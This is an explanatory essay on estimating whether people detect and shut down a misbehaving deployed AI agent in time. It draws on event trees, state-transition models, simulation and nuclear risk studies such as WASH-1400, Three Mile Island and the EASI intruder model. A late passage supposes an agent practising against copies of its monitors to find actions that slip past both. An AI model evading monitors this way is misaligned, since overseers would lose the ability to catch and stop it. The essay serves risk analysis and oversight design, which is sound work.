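# Modelling the timeline of AI deployment incidents and the chance of human detection and shutdown

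## The parts of an incident timeline and three ways to model it

An AI deployment incident begins when a system in use departs from its intended operation in a way that causes or could cause harm. For example, a software agent (a language model connected to tools that let it take actions) might copy confidential files to an outside server, delete a company's records or send unapproved payments. The severity of the incident depends a great deal on how fast people notice it and stop the system. For decades, engineers have studied whether people can intervene in time to limit harm, above all in nuclear power, and several groups now apply their methods to AI.

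The methods share some vocabulary. The initiating event is the first departure from intended operation, and analysts trace the incident forward from it. A barrier is any safeguard meant to keep an incident from starting or getting worse, such as a limit on which files the agent can open, a program that scans its actions, or an on-call engineer who can revoke its access. Detection and shutdown are the barriers that matter most once an incident has begun, and both take time.

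### Detection, response and the point of no return

Start a clock at the initiating event. The detection delay, Td, runs until a person or an automatic monitor recognises that something is wrong. The response delay, Tr, runs from that recognition until the system has actually stopped. Meanwhile the harm has its own schedule, and Th is the time at which it becomes irreversible. A shutdown is timely if

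Td + Tr < Th.

The analyst has to specify the harm before defining Th. If an agent deletes a database, the data loss becomes permanent only when the last backup expires, which may take weeks. But if the agent sends the database to a stranger, the loss of confidentiality is immediately permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one possible intervention sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene. Tr covers every step after "detect". The paper also notes that automatic limits can shorten Tr by acting before anyone understands the problem. The response can take up most of an incident, as in an accident without AI described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt a running machine. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts and became trapped in the steps. Riders walked past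 him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Td was close to zero, and nearly all of the delay was Tr.

Perez also had two language models code a large set of reported AI incidents, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Modellers cannot derive a value for Td or Tr from this share because it does not measure duration.

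Some harms leave no time for either delay. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve authors, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that only prevention, not detection, can work against irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is already much of the conclusion. An operator can sometimes make that assumption false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code, where a take-down might come only after the code has reached a product. It proposes holding the code back until it has passed review. In the notation above, this delays the start of the harm instead of speeding up the response. Some detections would still come after the code has gone through, so it also proposes a quarantine that traces and removes the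 agent's earlier contributions.

### Why the overall chance of detection is the wrong number

The overall probability of detection is the share of incidents that a person or system eventually notices, so it doesn't show whether detection comes early enough to prevent harm. A monitor that flags every data theft a week after the data has gone would detect 100% of thefts and prevent none of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki rightly count a detection as timely only while an effective response remains possible. They propose that researchers separately measure the chance of timely detection given a specified dangerous behaviour and the chance of successful intervention given timely detection. Under this definition, the deadline for detection is Th − Tr, not Th. If a shutdown takes six hours, an alarm three hours before the damage becomes permanent is too late.

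An example with made-up numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose Td averages 12 hours, Th averages 24 hours, and Tr is always 6 hours.

Averages alone are not enough because incidents differ. The simplest way to model this variation is with a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit time that an event happens in the next short interval, given that the process is still running. In this example, the rate is 1/12 per hour for detection and 1/24 per hour for irreversible harm. A constant rate makes waiting times exponentially distributed, so the chance that an incident is still undetected after t hours is exp(−t/12). Half of all detections then come within about 8 hours, but one incident in twenty goes unnoticed for more than 36. A constant rate also means that an incident that has run for ten hours without irreversible harm is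 as likely to cause it in the next hour as one that has just begun. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is often doubtful as a description of real incidents.

Detection and irreversible harm are competing events here, since whichever comes first rules out some of the later possibilities. To get the chance of a timely shutdown, suppose that detection comes at hour t. The system stops at hour t + 6, and the harm has not become irreversible by then with probability exp(−(t + 6)/24). Weight this by the chance density of a detection at hour t, which is (1/12) exp(−t/12), and integrate over all t. The factor exp(−6/24) does not depend on t and comes out in front. What remains is the chance that detection beats harm when the two race at constant rates, which is the detection rate divided by the sum of both:

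P(timely shutdown) = exp(−Tr/24) × (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/24) = 0.779 × 0.667 ≈ 0.52.

The same imaginary monitoring system therefore has four different scores, depending on the measure. It would detect every incident eventually if the agent kept running, and 86% of them within a day. It detects 67% before the harm becomes irreversible, and 52% of incidents end in a timely shutdown.

In the same formula, halving the average detection delay to 6 hours raises the chance of shutdown before harm to 0.62, while halving the response delay to 3 hours raises it to 0.59. With the other delay unchanged, instant detection would raise it only to 0.78 and instant response only to 0.67. If the harm took one hour on average instead of 24, only about one incident in 400 would be stopped in time, even with instant detection, because the six-hour response would almost always come too late.

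### The example as an event tree

An event tree is a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where a safeguard works or fails, with a probability on each branch. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes both as established techniques for building scenarios, the part of risk analysis that comes before quantification.

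The example needs only two branching points. Does detection come before irreversible harm? If it does, does the six-hour shutdown finish in time?

| Detection before irreversible harm? | Shutdown finished in time? | Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (0.667) | Yes (0.779) | Timely shutdown | 0.519 |
| Yes (0.667) | No (0.221) | Noticed, but stopped too late | 0.147 |
| No (0.333) | Not applicable | Harm before anyone noticed | 0.333 |

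Each path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it. The probability on the second branch must be conditional on the first, because the chance of A and B together is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls this rule essential to all computations of this kind. A fault tree for the same example would start from "irreversible harm", with probability 0.481, and trace it back to either harm before detection or detection followed by a response that was too slow.

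The tree is useful because it shows where failures occur. Slow detection accounts for 33 percentage points of the 48% of incidents that end badly, and slow response accounts for the other 15, so a manager who can fund only one improvement can at least see which stage causes more failures.

Engineers usually assign the "no" branches a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier does not work when needed. In the example, this probability is 0.221, but it accounts only for lateness. A shutdown mechanism can also break. If it broke in one attempt out of ten, independently of everything else, the chance of timely shutdown would fall from 0.52 to 0.47.

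The tree leaves out timing. The table doesn't show that 0.779 comes from a six-hour response and an average of 24 hours until harm, so a reader who applied the figure to a faster-moving incident would get the wrong answer without any warning. The single figure is also valid only because the hazard rate for harm is constant. If the hazard rate rose during the incident, a late detection would make the response less likely to finish before harm occurred than an early one would, and the tree would need a separate branch for each.

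### The example as a state-transition model

A state-transition model includes time. It lists the states a system can be in and gives either the probability of moving between them at each time step or the rate of moving per hour. When the next move depends only on the present state, the model is a Markov chain. Medical researchers use state-transition models to follow hypothetical groups of patients through an illness. *An Introductory Tutorial on Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with the states healthy, sick, sicker and dead. "Dead" is an absorbing state, which means the model never leaves it.

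An AI incident fits the same mould. The living states are "running undetected" and "detected, shutdown under way". The absorbing states are "shut down in time" and "irreversible harm". With steps of one hour, the rates above translate into these chances for an incident that is still undetected: 7.8% that detection comes first within the hour, 3.9% that irreversible harm does, and 88.2% that neither happens. (The conversion matters. A rate of 1/12 per hour is not quite a probability of 1/12, because a probability has to allow for the shrinking number of incidents still in play.)

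The six-hour response is awkward to model because, under the Markov assumption, the chance of leaving a state can't depend on how long the incident has been in it. A shutdown five hours along is treated the same as one that began a minute ago. The standard remedy is to split the state. *A Tutorial on Time-Dependent Cohort State-Transition Models in R* (Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this with tunnel states, each of which lasts exactly one step before the process either moves to the next tunnel state or leaves the tunnel. Here "shutdown under way" becomes six one-hour states in a row. In each state the incident has a 4.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, and an incident that survives all six moves to "shut down in time". The chance of surviving all six is about 0.959 to the sixth power, or 0.779, which matches the factor in the formula.

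This repair increases the number of states from four to nine, and with one-minute steps the tunnel alone would need 360. A modeller could instead keep a single state with an exit rate of 1/6 per hour, which preserves the six-hour average but makes the fixed delay random. This shortcut gives 0.53 instead of 0.52, a small error. If the response takes 24 hours, however, the shortcut gives 0.33 instead of 0.25, because random delays include a few very short ones that raise the average.

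Unlike the event tree, this model shows how outcomes develop over time. No shutdown can finish in the first six hours, and 22% of incidents reach irreversible harm in that time. By 12 hours, 27% of incidents have ended in a timely shutdown and 36% in irreversible harm, with the rest still unresolved. By 24 hours, 46% have ended in a timely shutdown and 45% in irreversible harm. Someone deciding whether to pay for night staff needs figures like these. The probabilities can also vary with the time of day, so that detection is more likely during office hours than at 3 a.m.

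The model's weakness is that it ignores any history its states don't record. If an agent's chance of being caught depends on which tools it has already used, or on whether an earlier alarm was false, the modeller has to add states for each of those histories. Otherwise the model treats incidents with different histories as identical, and its hourly output doesn't show that it has done so.

### The example as a Monte Carlo simulation

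Monte Carlo simulation avoids the algebra by having a computer draw the uncertain inputs at random many times and record the spread of results. For each simulated incident, the computer draws a detection delay (12 hours on average) and a harm time (24 hours on average), adds 6 hours to the detection delay, and checks whether the total is shorter than the harm time.

One draw might give detection at 8.3 hours and irreversible harm at 16.6. The shutdown finishes at 14.3 hours, before the harm. Another draw might give detection at 19.3 hours and harm at 22.0. Detection then comes almost three hours before the harm, but the shutdown finishes too late, at 25.3 hours. After 10,000 draws, the share of timely shutdowns will usually fall between 0.51 and 0.53. With only 100 draws, the error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the number of draws should be reported with the result.

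For this small example, one line of algebra gives the exact answer faster than the simulation does. The simulation becomes useful when the assumptions are less simple. All three versions so far have treated Td and Th as independent. Suppose instead that slower-moving incidents are also harder to detect, and that Th is always exactly twice Td. Both averages are unchanged, but the chance of a timely shutdown rises to 0.61. A simulation can handle any such link between the inputs with a small change to how it draws them. It can also take response times from a log of past drills, without a formula for their distribution.

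The drawback of a simulation is that it gives an answer without an explanation. The formula shows that the proportional effect of the response delay has an upper limit, but a user of the simulation would have to change the inputs one at a time to find that out. Few readers of the result will see the independence assumption either, because it is in the code.

### When the averages themselves are uncertain

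The example so far assumes known averages, but almost nobody knows them for AI systems. Murray and colleagues note how little data exists on harms that can be linked directly to AI, so they question experts in a structured way and use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. Incident logs are of limited help, partly because of censoring, which means that observation ends before the event of interest has happened, so the log gives only a lower limit on its time.

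Two kinds of uncertainty are worth separating. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a known probability of one in six, and only the next throw is uncertain. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, which is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the spread of detection delays around 12 hours is chance variation, while not knowing whether the true average is 12 hours is ignorance.

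Suppose, then, that the average detection delay is equally likely to be 4 hours or 36, perhaps because nobody has checked whether a newly installed monitor recognises this sort of behaviour. The chance of timely shutdown is 0.67 if the average is 4 hours and 0.31 if it is 36, so the overall chance is the mean of the two, about 0.49. A common shortcut is to average the delays first and put the resulting 20 hours into the formula, but this gives about 0.42, which is too low.

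The two answers differ because the formula is curved. Cutting the average detection time from 20 hours to 4 raises the chance of a timely shutdown by 24 percentage points, while increasing it from 20 to 36 lowers the chance by only 11. Here the shortcut underestimates the chance, but it can also overestimate it. If the average detection time is known to be 12 hours and the average time to irreversible harm is equally likely to be 8 or 40 hours, the correct answer is about 0.43. Using the mean of those two, the original 24 hours, gives 0.52. An operator who uses a single best guess for how long the harm takes will overrate the system's safety.

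Not knowing the true average also makes the outcomes of different incidents dependent on each other, which chance variation does not. Suppose a company with the unchecked monitor has several incidents. The 4-hour average applies to all of them if the monitor recognises the behaviour, and the 36-hour average applies to all of them if it doesn't. The outcomes are independent given the true average, but since nobody knows it, each outcome is evidence about the next. One failure to stop an incident in time makes the 36-hour average more likely, and the chance of stopping the next incident drops from 0.49 to 0.43.

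The gap widens over a run of incidents. If ten incidents are independent and each has a 0.49 chance of timely shutdown, the probability of stopping two or fewer in time is about 6%. Averaging over the shared unknown raises that probability to about 18%. The expected number of timely shutdowns is nearly five in both calculations, so a report that gave only the expected number would not show the difference.

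A simulation reproduces this only if it draws one average for the whole run and then uses it for all ten incidents. Drawing a new average for every incident still gives 0.49 for each, but the correlation disappears and bad runs look three times rarer than they are. The correlation doesn't require any physical link between the incidents, so it is a different problem from common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for one shared reason, such as two alarms on the same power supply. Better wiring would not reduce the uncertainty about the average, but testing the monitor would, because once the company knows which average is true, only chance variation is left.

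## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the time operators have to act

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of incident data in the early 1970s. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so nobody could estimate the chance of an accident by counting past ones. The government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study to estimate it. The work took three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number.

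By the NRC's account, the Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Some officials had doubts about trying it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

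### How the study built an accident sequence

Before the Reactor Safety Study, safety analysts specified how much redundancy a plant needed but did not ask what would happen if a whole safety system failed anyway. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability. The study's appendix *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (NRC, 1975) describes this approach.

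The Reactor Safety Study's teaching example starts with a large pipe break. The team listed the systems that could affect what happened next, in the order they come into play: electric power, emergency core cooling, removal of radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. Each system either works or fails, which gives 16 sequences. Many of these are physically impossible. None of the other systems can run without electric power, so the team removed the sequences in which they did, which cut the number by about half. The team also counted partial success as failure, because they couldn't reliably calculate what a partly cooled core would do.

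The team then needed a probability for each branch. Complete failures of a safety system were too rare to estimate by counting them, so the team used fault trees. In their illustration, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating-current supply or the direct-current supply fails. If each fails with probability 0.001, the probability of losing power is about 0.002. The alternating-current supply fails only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail. The team kept breaking failures down in this way until they reached events with recorded failure rates, such as a pump not starting or a maintenance crew leaving a valve closed. Reactors had too little operating history to provide these rates, so most of the data came from other industries, including fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants.

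One of the study's accident sequences begins when a pressurised-water reactor loses grid power. The reactor shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The normal cooling system needs grid power to remove this heat. If the backup system, called auxiliary feedwater, also fails, the operators have about an hour to restore grid power.

| Step in the sequence | Study's value | Running product, per reactor-year |
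| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power fails | 0.2 per reactor-year | 0.2 |
| Auxiliary feedwater fails, given no grid power | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power returns too late for the containment's safety systems | about 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Containment ruptures under pressure | about 0.6 | 0.000002 |

In the third row, the core melts, with a probability of 6 in a million per reactor-year. The study estimated the probability of a core melt of any kind at about one in 20,000, or 50 in a million.

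The value for auxiliary feedwater is conditional on the row above it. The system fails on 0.00004 of demands when grid power is available and nearly four times as often when it isn't, largely because its electric pumps then depend on the diesel generators, and two reactors at the plant under study shared one of the diesels. Using the lower figure would have given 1.6 core melts in a million instead of 6.

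The third row is the chance that the response takes longer than the hour available. The fourth row covers the next two hours, and it doesn't fit a constant hazard rate. If crews restored power at a constant rate that left 20% of outages unresolved after one hour, only 4% of those would remain unresolved two hours later, but the study used about half. Outages that have already lasted an hour tend to be the difficult ones. A modeller who assumed a constant rate would have made the last two rows about twelve times too small.

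### The dispute over the error bars

The Reactor Safety Study gave most component failure rates a range whose upper end was 10 or 100 times its lower end, and for a few the upper end was 1,000 times the lower. It carried these ranges through the trees by Monte Carlo simulation and concluded that the final accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

A review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis rejected that range. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but according to an NRC summary they believed the error bounds were generally far too narrow. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had commended the method itself. In a statement quoted by WISE International,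 an anti-nuclear group, the NRC then said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

Defenders of the study conceded part of the point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen had said, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, thought the bounds might be too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

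A simulation can only carry forward the uncertainty included in its inputs. When a total adds up many separate failure rates, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The errors don't cancel if data from other industries make all reactor pumps look more reliable than they are. The error bars also leave out the uncertainty from any accident sequence that nobody thought of.

### Alarms without a diagnosis at Three Mile Island

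In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater and shut down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The emergency injection pumps started automatically. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared that the system was filling completely with water. The commission accepted that the accident would have stayed minor if they had left the pumps alone, but it did not think "operator error" explained the fundamental causes. The written emergency procedure did not explain that a stuck valve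 meant a continuing loss of coolant, and the regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

WASH-1400, by contrast, attributed about 20 core melts per million reactor-years in its pressurised-water reactor to openings between half an inch and two inches across, and about 3 to large breaks. The study had therefore identified the right class of accident four years earlier. But an event tree that branches only on whether the injection pumps start would count this accident as a success. It also needs a branch for whether the crew understands the situation well enough to leave the pumps running.

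The detection delay was close to zero, since the crew knew almost at once that something was wrong. Almost all of the delay came between the alarm and the correct explanation. More alarms would probably not have shortened it. One shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The crew was also qualified, having scored above the national average in licensing, according to BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability*, which also describes an earlier warning. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also interrupted injection, but they closed a backup valve before the core was damaged.

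### How the chance of a missed diagnosis falls with time

Human reliability analysis is the part of PRA that estimates how often people fail at the tasks a plant depends on. Its standard manual, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, began as a draft by Swain and Guttmann (1980). Sandia National Laboratories' final edition followed in 1983.

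For diagnosis, the handbook uses a time-reliability curve. The curve gives the chance that nobody in the control room has correctly diagnosed an event by a given time after the alarms. These are the nominal values for a single event, in the form that later manuals usually reproduce:

| Minutes since the alarms | Chance of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | none |
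| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 | 30 |

An uncertainty factor of 10 means the true value could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. The numbers rest on specialists' judgement, because there were far too few real accidents with a timed diagnosis. This includes the estimate that one crew in 100,000 would still not have diagnosed the accident after a day.

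To use the curve, an analyst first works out how much time the crew has to diagnose the problem. Suppose a core will suffer damage 60 minutes after the alarms and the corrective action takes 30 minutes. That leaves 30 minutes for diagnosis, and the chance of failure is 0.001. If the action takes 40 minutes, only 20 remain for diagnosis, and the chance of failure rises tenfold to 0.01, even though the crew thinks just as quickly.

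The chance of failure falls more slowly as time passes. Between 10 and 30 minutes it drops tenfold every ten minutes, a constant hazard rate of 0.23 diagnoses per minute. The rate falls to about 0.08 over the next half hour and averages 0.0016 after the first hour. A crew that has been wrong for an hour has probably settled on a mistaken explanation and is interpreting each new reading to fit it. Extending the early rate to 60 minutes would give a failure chance of one in a million instead of one in 10,000.

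Even the flattened curve looks optimistic compared with Three Mile Island, where the valve stayed open for 142 minutes. The table puts the chance of so long a failure below one in 10,000. One accident can't establish a probability, and the nominal values are for events that crews have trained for. An analyst could raise them for an unfamiliar event, but how far is again a matter of judgement. Three decades later, Ekanem (2013), in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)*, still listed poor reproducibility and the lack of an explicit causal model among the field's problems. The NRC designed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce differences between analysts' results.

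### Failures that barriers share

Rasmussen's team spent much of their effort on common-cause failures, which they called common-mode failures. In one example, two valves in a row keep high-pressure coolant out of low-pressure pipes, and an accident happens only if both fail. Nobody could tell during operation whether one valve had already failed, so the plant might run for a long time with only one working. The team estimated that an independent monthly test would make the double failure about 20 times less likely. A company with two AI monitors has the same problem if one of them has stopped reading the logs and nobody has noticed.

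The simplest correction for shared failures in nuclear PRA is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures have a shared cause and disable both barriers together, while the rest happen independently. If each barrier fails with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will both miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are independent. If a fifth of each monitor's misses are shared, both miss the same 2% of incidents. Each monitor's remaining misses, 8% of incidents, are independent and overlap on another 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08), so both monitors miss about 2.6% in total.

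About three-quarters of that 2.6% comes from shared failures, which extra monitors of the same sort can't reduce. A third monitor would lower the rate to about 2.05%, and adding more could not bring it below 2%. The correction is also larger for more reliable barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent. If a tenth of their failures are shared, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

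Reactor analysts estimate β from operating records. A company with two AI monitors could estimate it by running both on the same 1,000 staged incidents and counting how many both miss. It should expect about 10 joint misses if the monitors are independent and about 26 if a fifth of the misses are shared, a difference large enough to detect. The accuracy of the estimate will depend on how closely the staged incidents resemble real ones.

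### Which assumptions carry over to AI

Rasmussen's team could list failures in advance because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel. They could work outward from melting and screen thousands of possible paths. AI has no equivalent event that must precede all serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that classical PRA is a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because language models work in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that mask their errors.

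The objection has less force when the analysis covers one deployed agent and one kind of harm. An agent can send a customer database outside the company only through connections and accounts it can reach, and engineers can list most of these. The list may miss a connection nobody knew about, but it is finite and engineers can check it. A fault tree, which starts from the harm, therefore transfers to AI better than an event tree, which needs a list of every way the agent might first go wrong.

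The assumption of stable components holds only for part of an AI system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network in this way. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change a model's behaviour, so a failure rate measured in March may be a poor estimate for the model running in April. A company can measure failure rates for the more conventional systems around the model, such as log storage, the tool that revokes an agent's access and the rota of on-call staff.

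AI developers can collect failure data more easily than Rasmussen could, because they can run an agent thousands of times in a test environment without hurting anyone. Even so, 3,000 runs without a failure show only that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that handles a million tasks could still cause close to a thousand incidents. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are typical of real use, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that some capabilities may appear only in deployment.

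The assumption that barriers fail independently was already doubtful for pumps and diesel generators, and it is harder to defend for software. Two monitors may run on the same language model, read the same log, or alert the same engineer, who may be asleep. A 2026 barrier model of losing control of AI has the same problem because it multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system could discover and exploit failure modes its designers didn't know about. That would make it more like the intruders that site-security engineers plan for than like a coolant leak, which doesn't target weak points. If so, the joint miss rate of two monitors is no longer useful. A 1% rate means that one incident in a hundred gets past both monitors when incidents arise without regard to them. An agent that could practise against copies of both monitors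 might find the kind of action that gets through and use it every time. The nuclear calculation remains reasonable for failures that involve no strategy, such as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder.

The assumption about operators is the weakest. The handbook's curve describes licensed crews who sit in a familiar control room around the clock and have rehearsed many of the alarms. An engineer who gets a message at 3 a.m. about an agent's strange network traffic may never have seen such an alert, so there is no reason to expect the engineer's chance of failure to be 0.001 after half an hour. A company can measure the beginning of its own curve with unannounced drills, but 20 drills would show only roughly where the chance of failure falls to 0.1, and measuring lower values would take thousands.

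The first row of the table does apply to AI incidents. It gives even trained crews no chance of diagnosing a problem within one minute, and an AI agent can send out a database in less time. For harms that fast, a safety calculation should set the failure probability of human diagnosis to 1 and rely on automatic limits.

### Adapting the method with wider estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues agree that the classical method doesn't fit, so their "PRA for AI" framework replaces precise probabilities with bands, such as orders of magnitude for likelihood and severity. To reduce the chance of overlooking a hazard, assessors systematically review an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harm and backwards from harm to the system. They record the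 evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Written assumptions help readers see which ones a new model release has made false. The bands show uncertainty better than a single number does, but the range widens quickly as they are multiplied along a sequence. Suppose an assessor could place the first three rows of the reactor example only within a factor of ten: 0.1 to 1, then 0.0001 to 0.001, then 0.1 to 1 again. The product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A manager could still use that range to rank risks, but not to decide whether a second night engineer is worth the money. The report card also rates likelihood and severity, so estimating the chance of a timely shutdown requires finding the detection and response delays separately.

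The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues calls the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this is not an outside endorsement. Their reservations are about AI risk modelling as a whole. They see no consensus on what the state of the art is, although European rules already require developers to use it. They write that current frameworks can't handle the number of interacting variables, let alone adjust their probability estimates as conditions change. One remedy they discuss is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends explicitly on the events that lead to it. This would show the dependence between two monitors, which is hidden when their probabilities are simply multiplied together. The network still needs conditional probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

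In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which are fixed guarantees against events the industry considers unacceptable. They want the same for AI but concede that the opacity of current models makes strong guarantees difficult, so they call for research into systems that engineers can prove are safe.

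Operators can set some fixed limits outside the model before that research is done. An engineer can't prove that an agent will never try to send a database to a stranger, but can give the agent an account with no permission to read the database. That limit can fail through a configuration error or a flaw in the software that enforces it, but component testing can find such failures. The limit also works without anyone having to diagnose the agent's behaviour in time.

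## A site-security model of detecting intruders early enough to stop them

Nuclear sites also have to plan for thieves and saboteurs, who deliberately look for weak points. In the 1970s Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico developed Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (*EASI*, Bennett 1977), a method for estimating whether guards would reach such an intruder in time. An analyst could run it on a programmable pocket calculator.

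Interruption means the guards arrive before the intruder has finished. EASI doesn't estimate their chance of then winning the fight. Sasser (1977), in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67*, assumes the guards can at least delay the intruder until reinforcements come.

### How EASI calculates the chance of interruption

The analyst chooses one path to the target and divides it into tasks, such as crossing a yard or forcing a lock. The calculation then needs these inputs:

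- P(D), the probability of detection at each sensor, where every sensor sits at the start of a task
- the mean and standard deviation of the time each task takes, which together give the delay after each sensor
- P(C), the probability that word of an alarm reaches the guards
- the mean and standard deviation of the guards' response time

The probability that a sensor raises an alarm and the guards hear of it is P(A) = P(D) × P(C). EASI then compares the time the intruder still needs with the time the guards take, which in the earlier notation are Th − Td and Tr. Let m be the guards' average margin, the mean time the intruder still needs minus the mean response time. Let s be the standard deviation of that margin. To get s, add the variances of the response time and of all the remaining tasks, and take the square root. The chance that the guards arrive in time after an alarm is

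P(R|A) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7 × m/s)).

This is a shortcut for the normal distribution, accurate to about one percentage point. It gives 0.50 when the average margin is zero and 0.85 when the margin is one standard deviation. The probability of interruption adds up the sensors along the path:

P(I) = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + (1 − P(A₁))P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + (1 − P(A₁))(1 − P(A₂))P(A₃)P(R|A₃) + …

Each term is the chance that a particular sensor gives the guards their first alarm and that they arrive in time. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook on physical protection, still defines the result the same way.

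In Sasser's test problem, a saboteur climbs a fence, forces a locked exterior door, follows two corridors and forces another locked door to reach vital equipment. An outdoor camera detects 30% of intruders, and the alarm on each locked door detects 97%. The guards receive 90% of alarms and need four minutes to respond. When the exterior door's alarm sounds, the saboteur still needs 4.19 minutes on average, so the guards have about 11 seconds to spare. The probability that the guards interrupt the saboteur is 0.71.

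A year later, *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) modelled the same sensors and guards on a slightly shorter route, with 3.6 minutes left after the exterior door. The 35-second difference cut the probability of interruption to 0.35. Increasing the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 raised it to 0.75, and halving the guards' response time instead raised it to 0.91.

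The calculator also gave the probability of interruption with the inner door's alarm as the only sensor, about 10⁻¹⁸. That alarm detects 97% of intruders, but by then the saboteur needs only six more seconds. Nobody knows response times well enough to take the figure literally, but the alarm is clearly useless for interrupting the saboteur.

### The critical detection point

This example uses made-up numbers for three layers to show how the terms combine. Guards take five minutes on average to respond, every alarm reaches them, and the standard deviation of the margin is one minute at every layer.

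| Layer | Chance of detection | Minutes the intruder still needs | Chance guards arrive in time | Chance the first alarm comes here | Contribution to interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.95 | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| Door | 0.5 | 5.25 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.210 |
| Vault | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.016 |

The sensors detect the intruder with probability 0.965, but the guards interrupt the attack with probability only about 0.51. In about 45% of attacks, an alarm goes off but the guards arrive too late. The table can be read row by row as an event tree, which is how the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) draws EASI.

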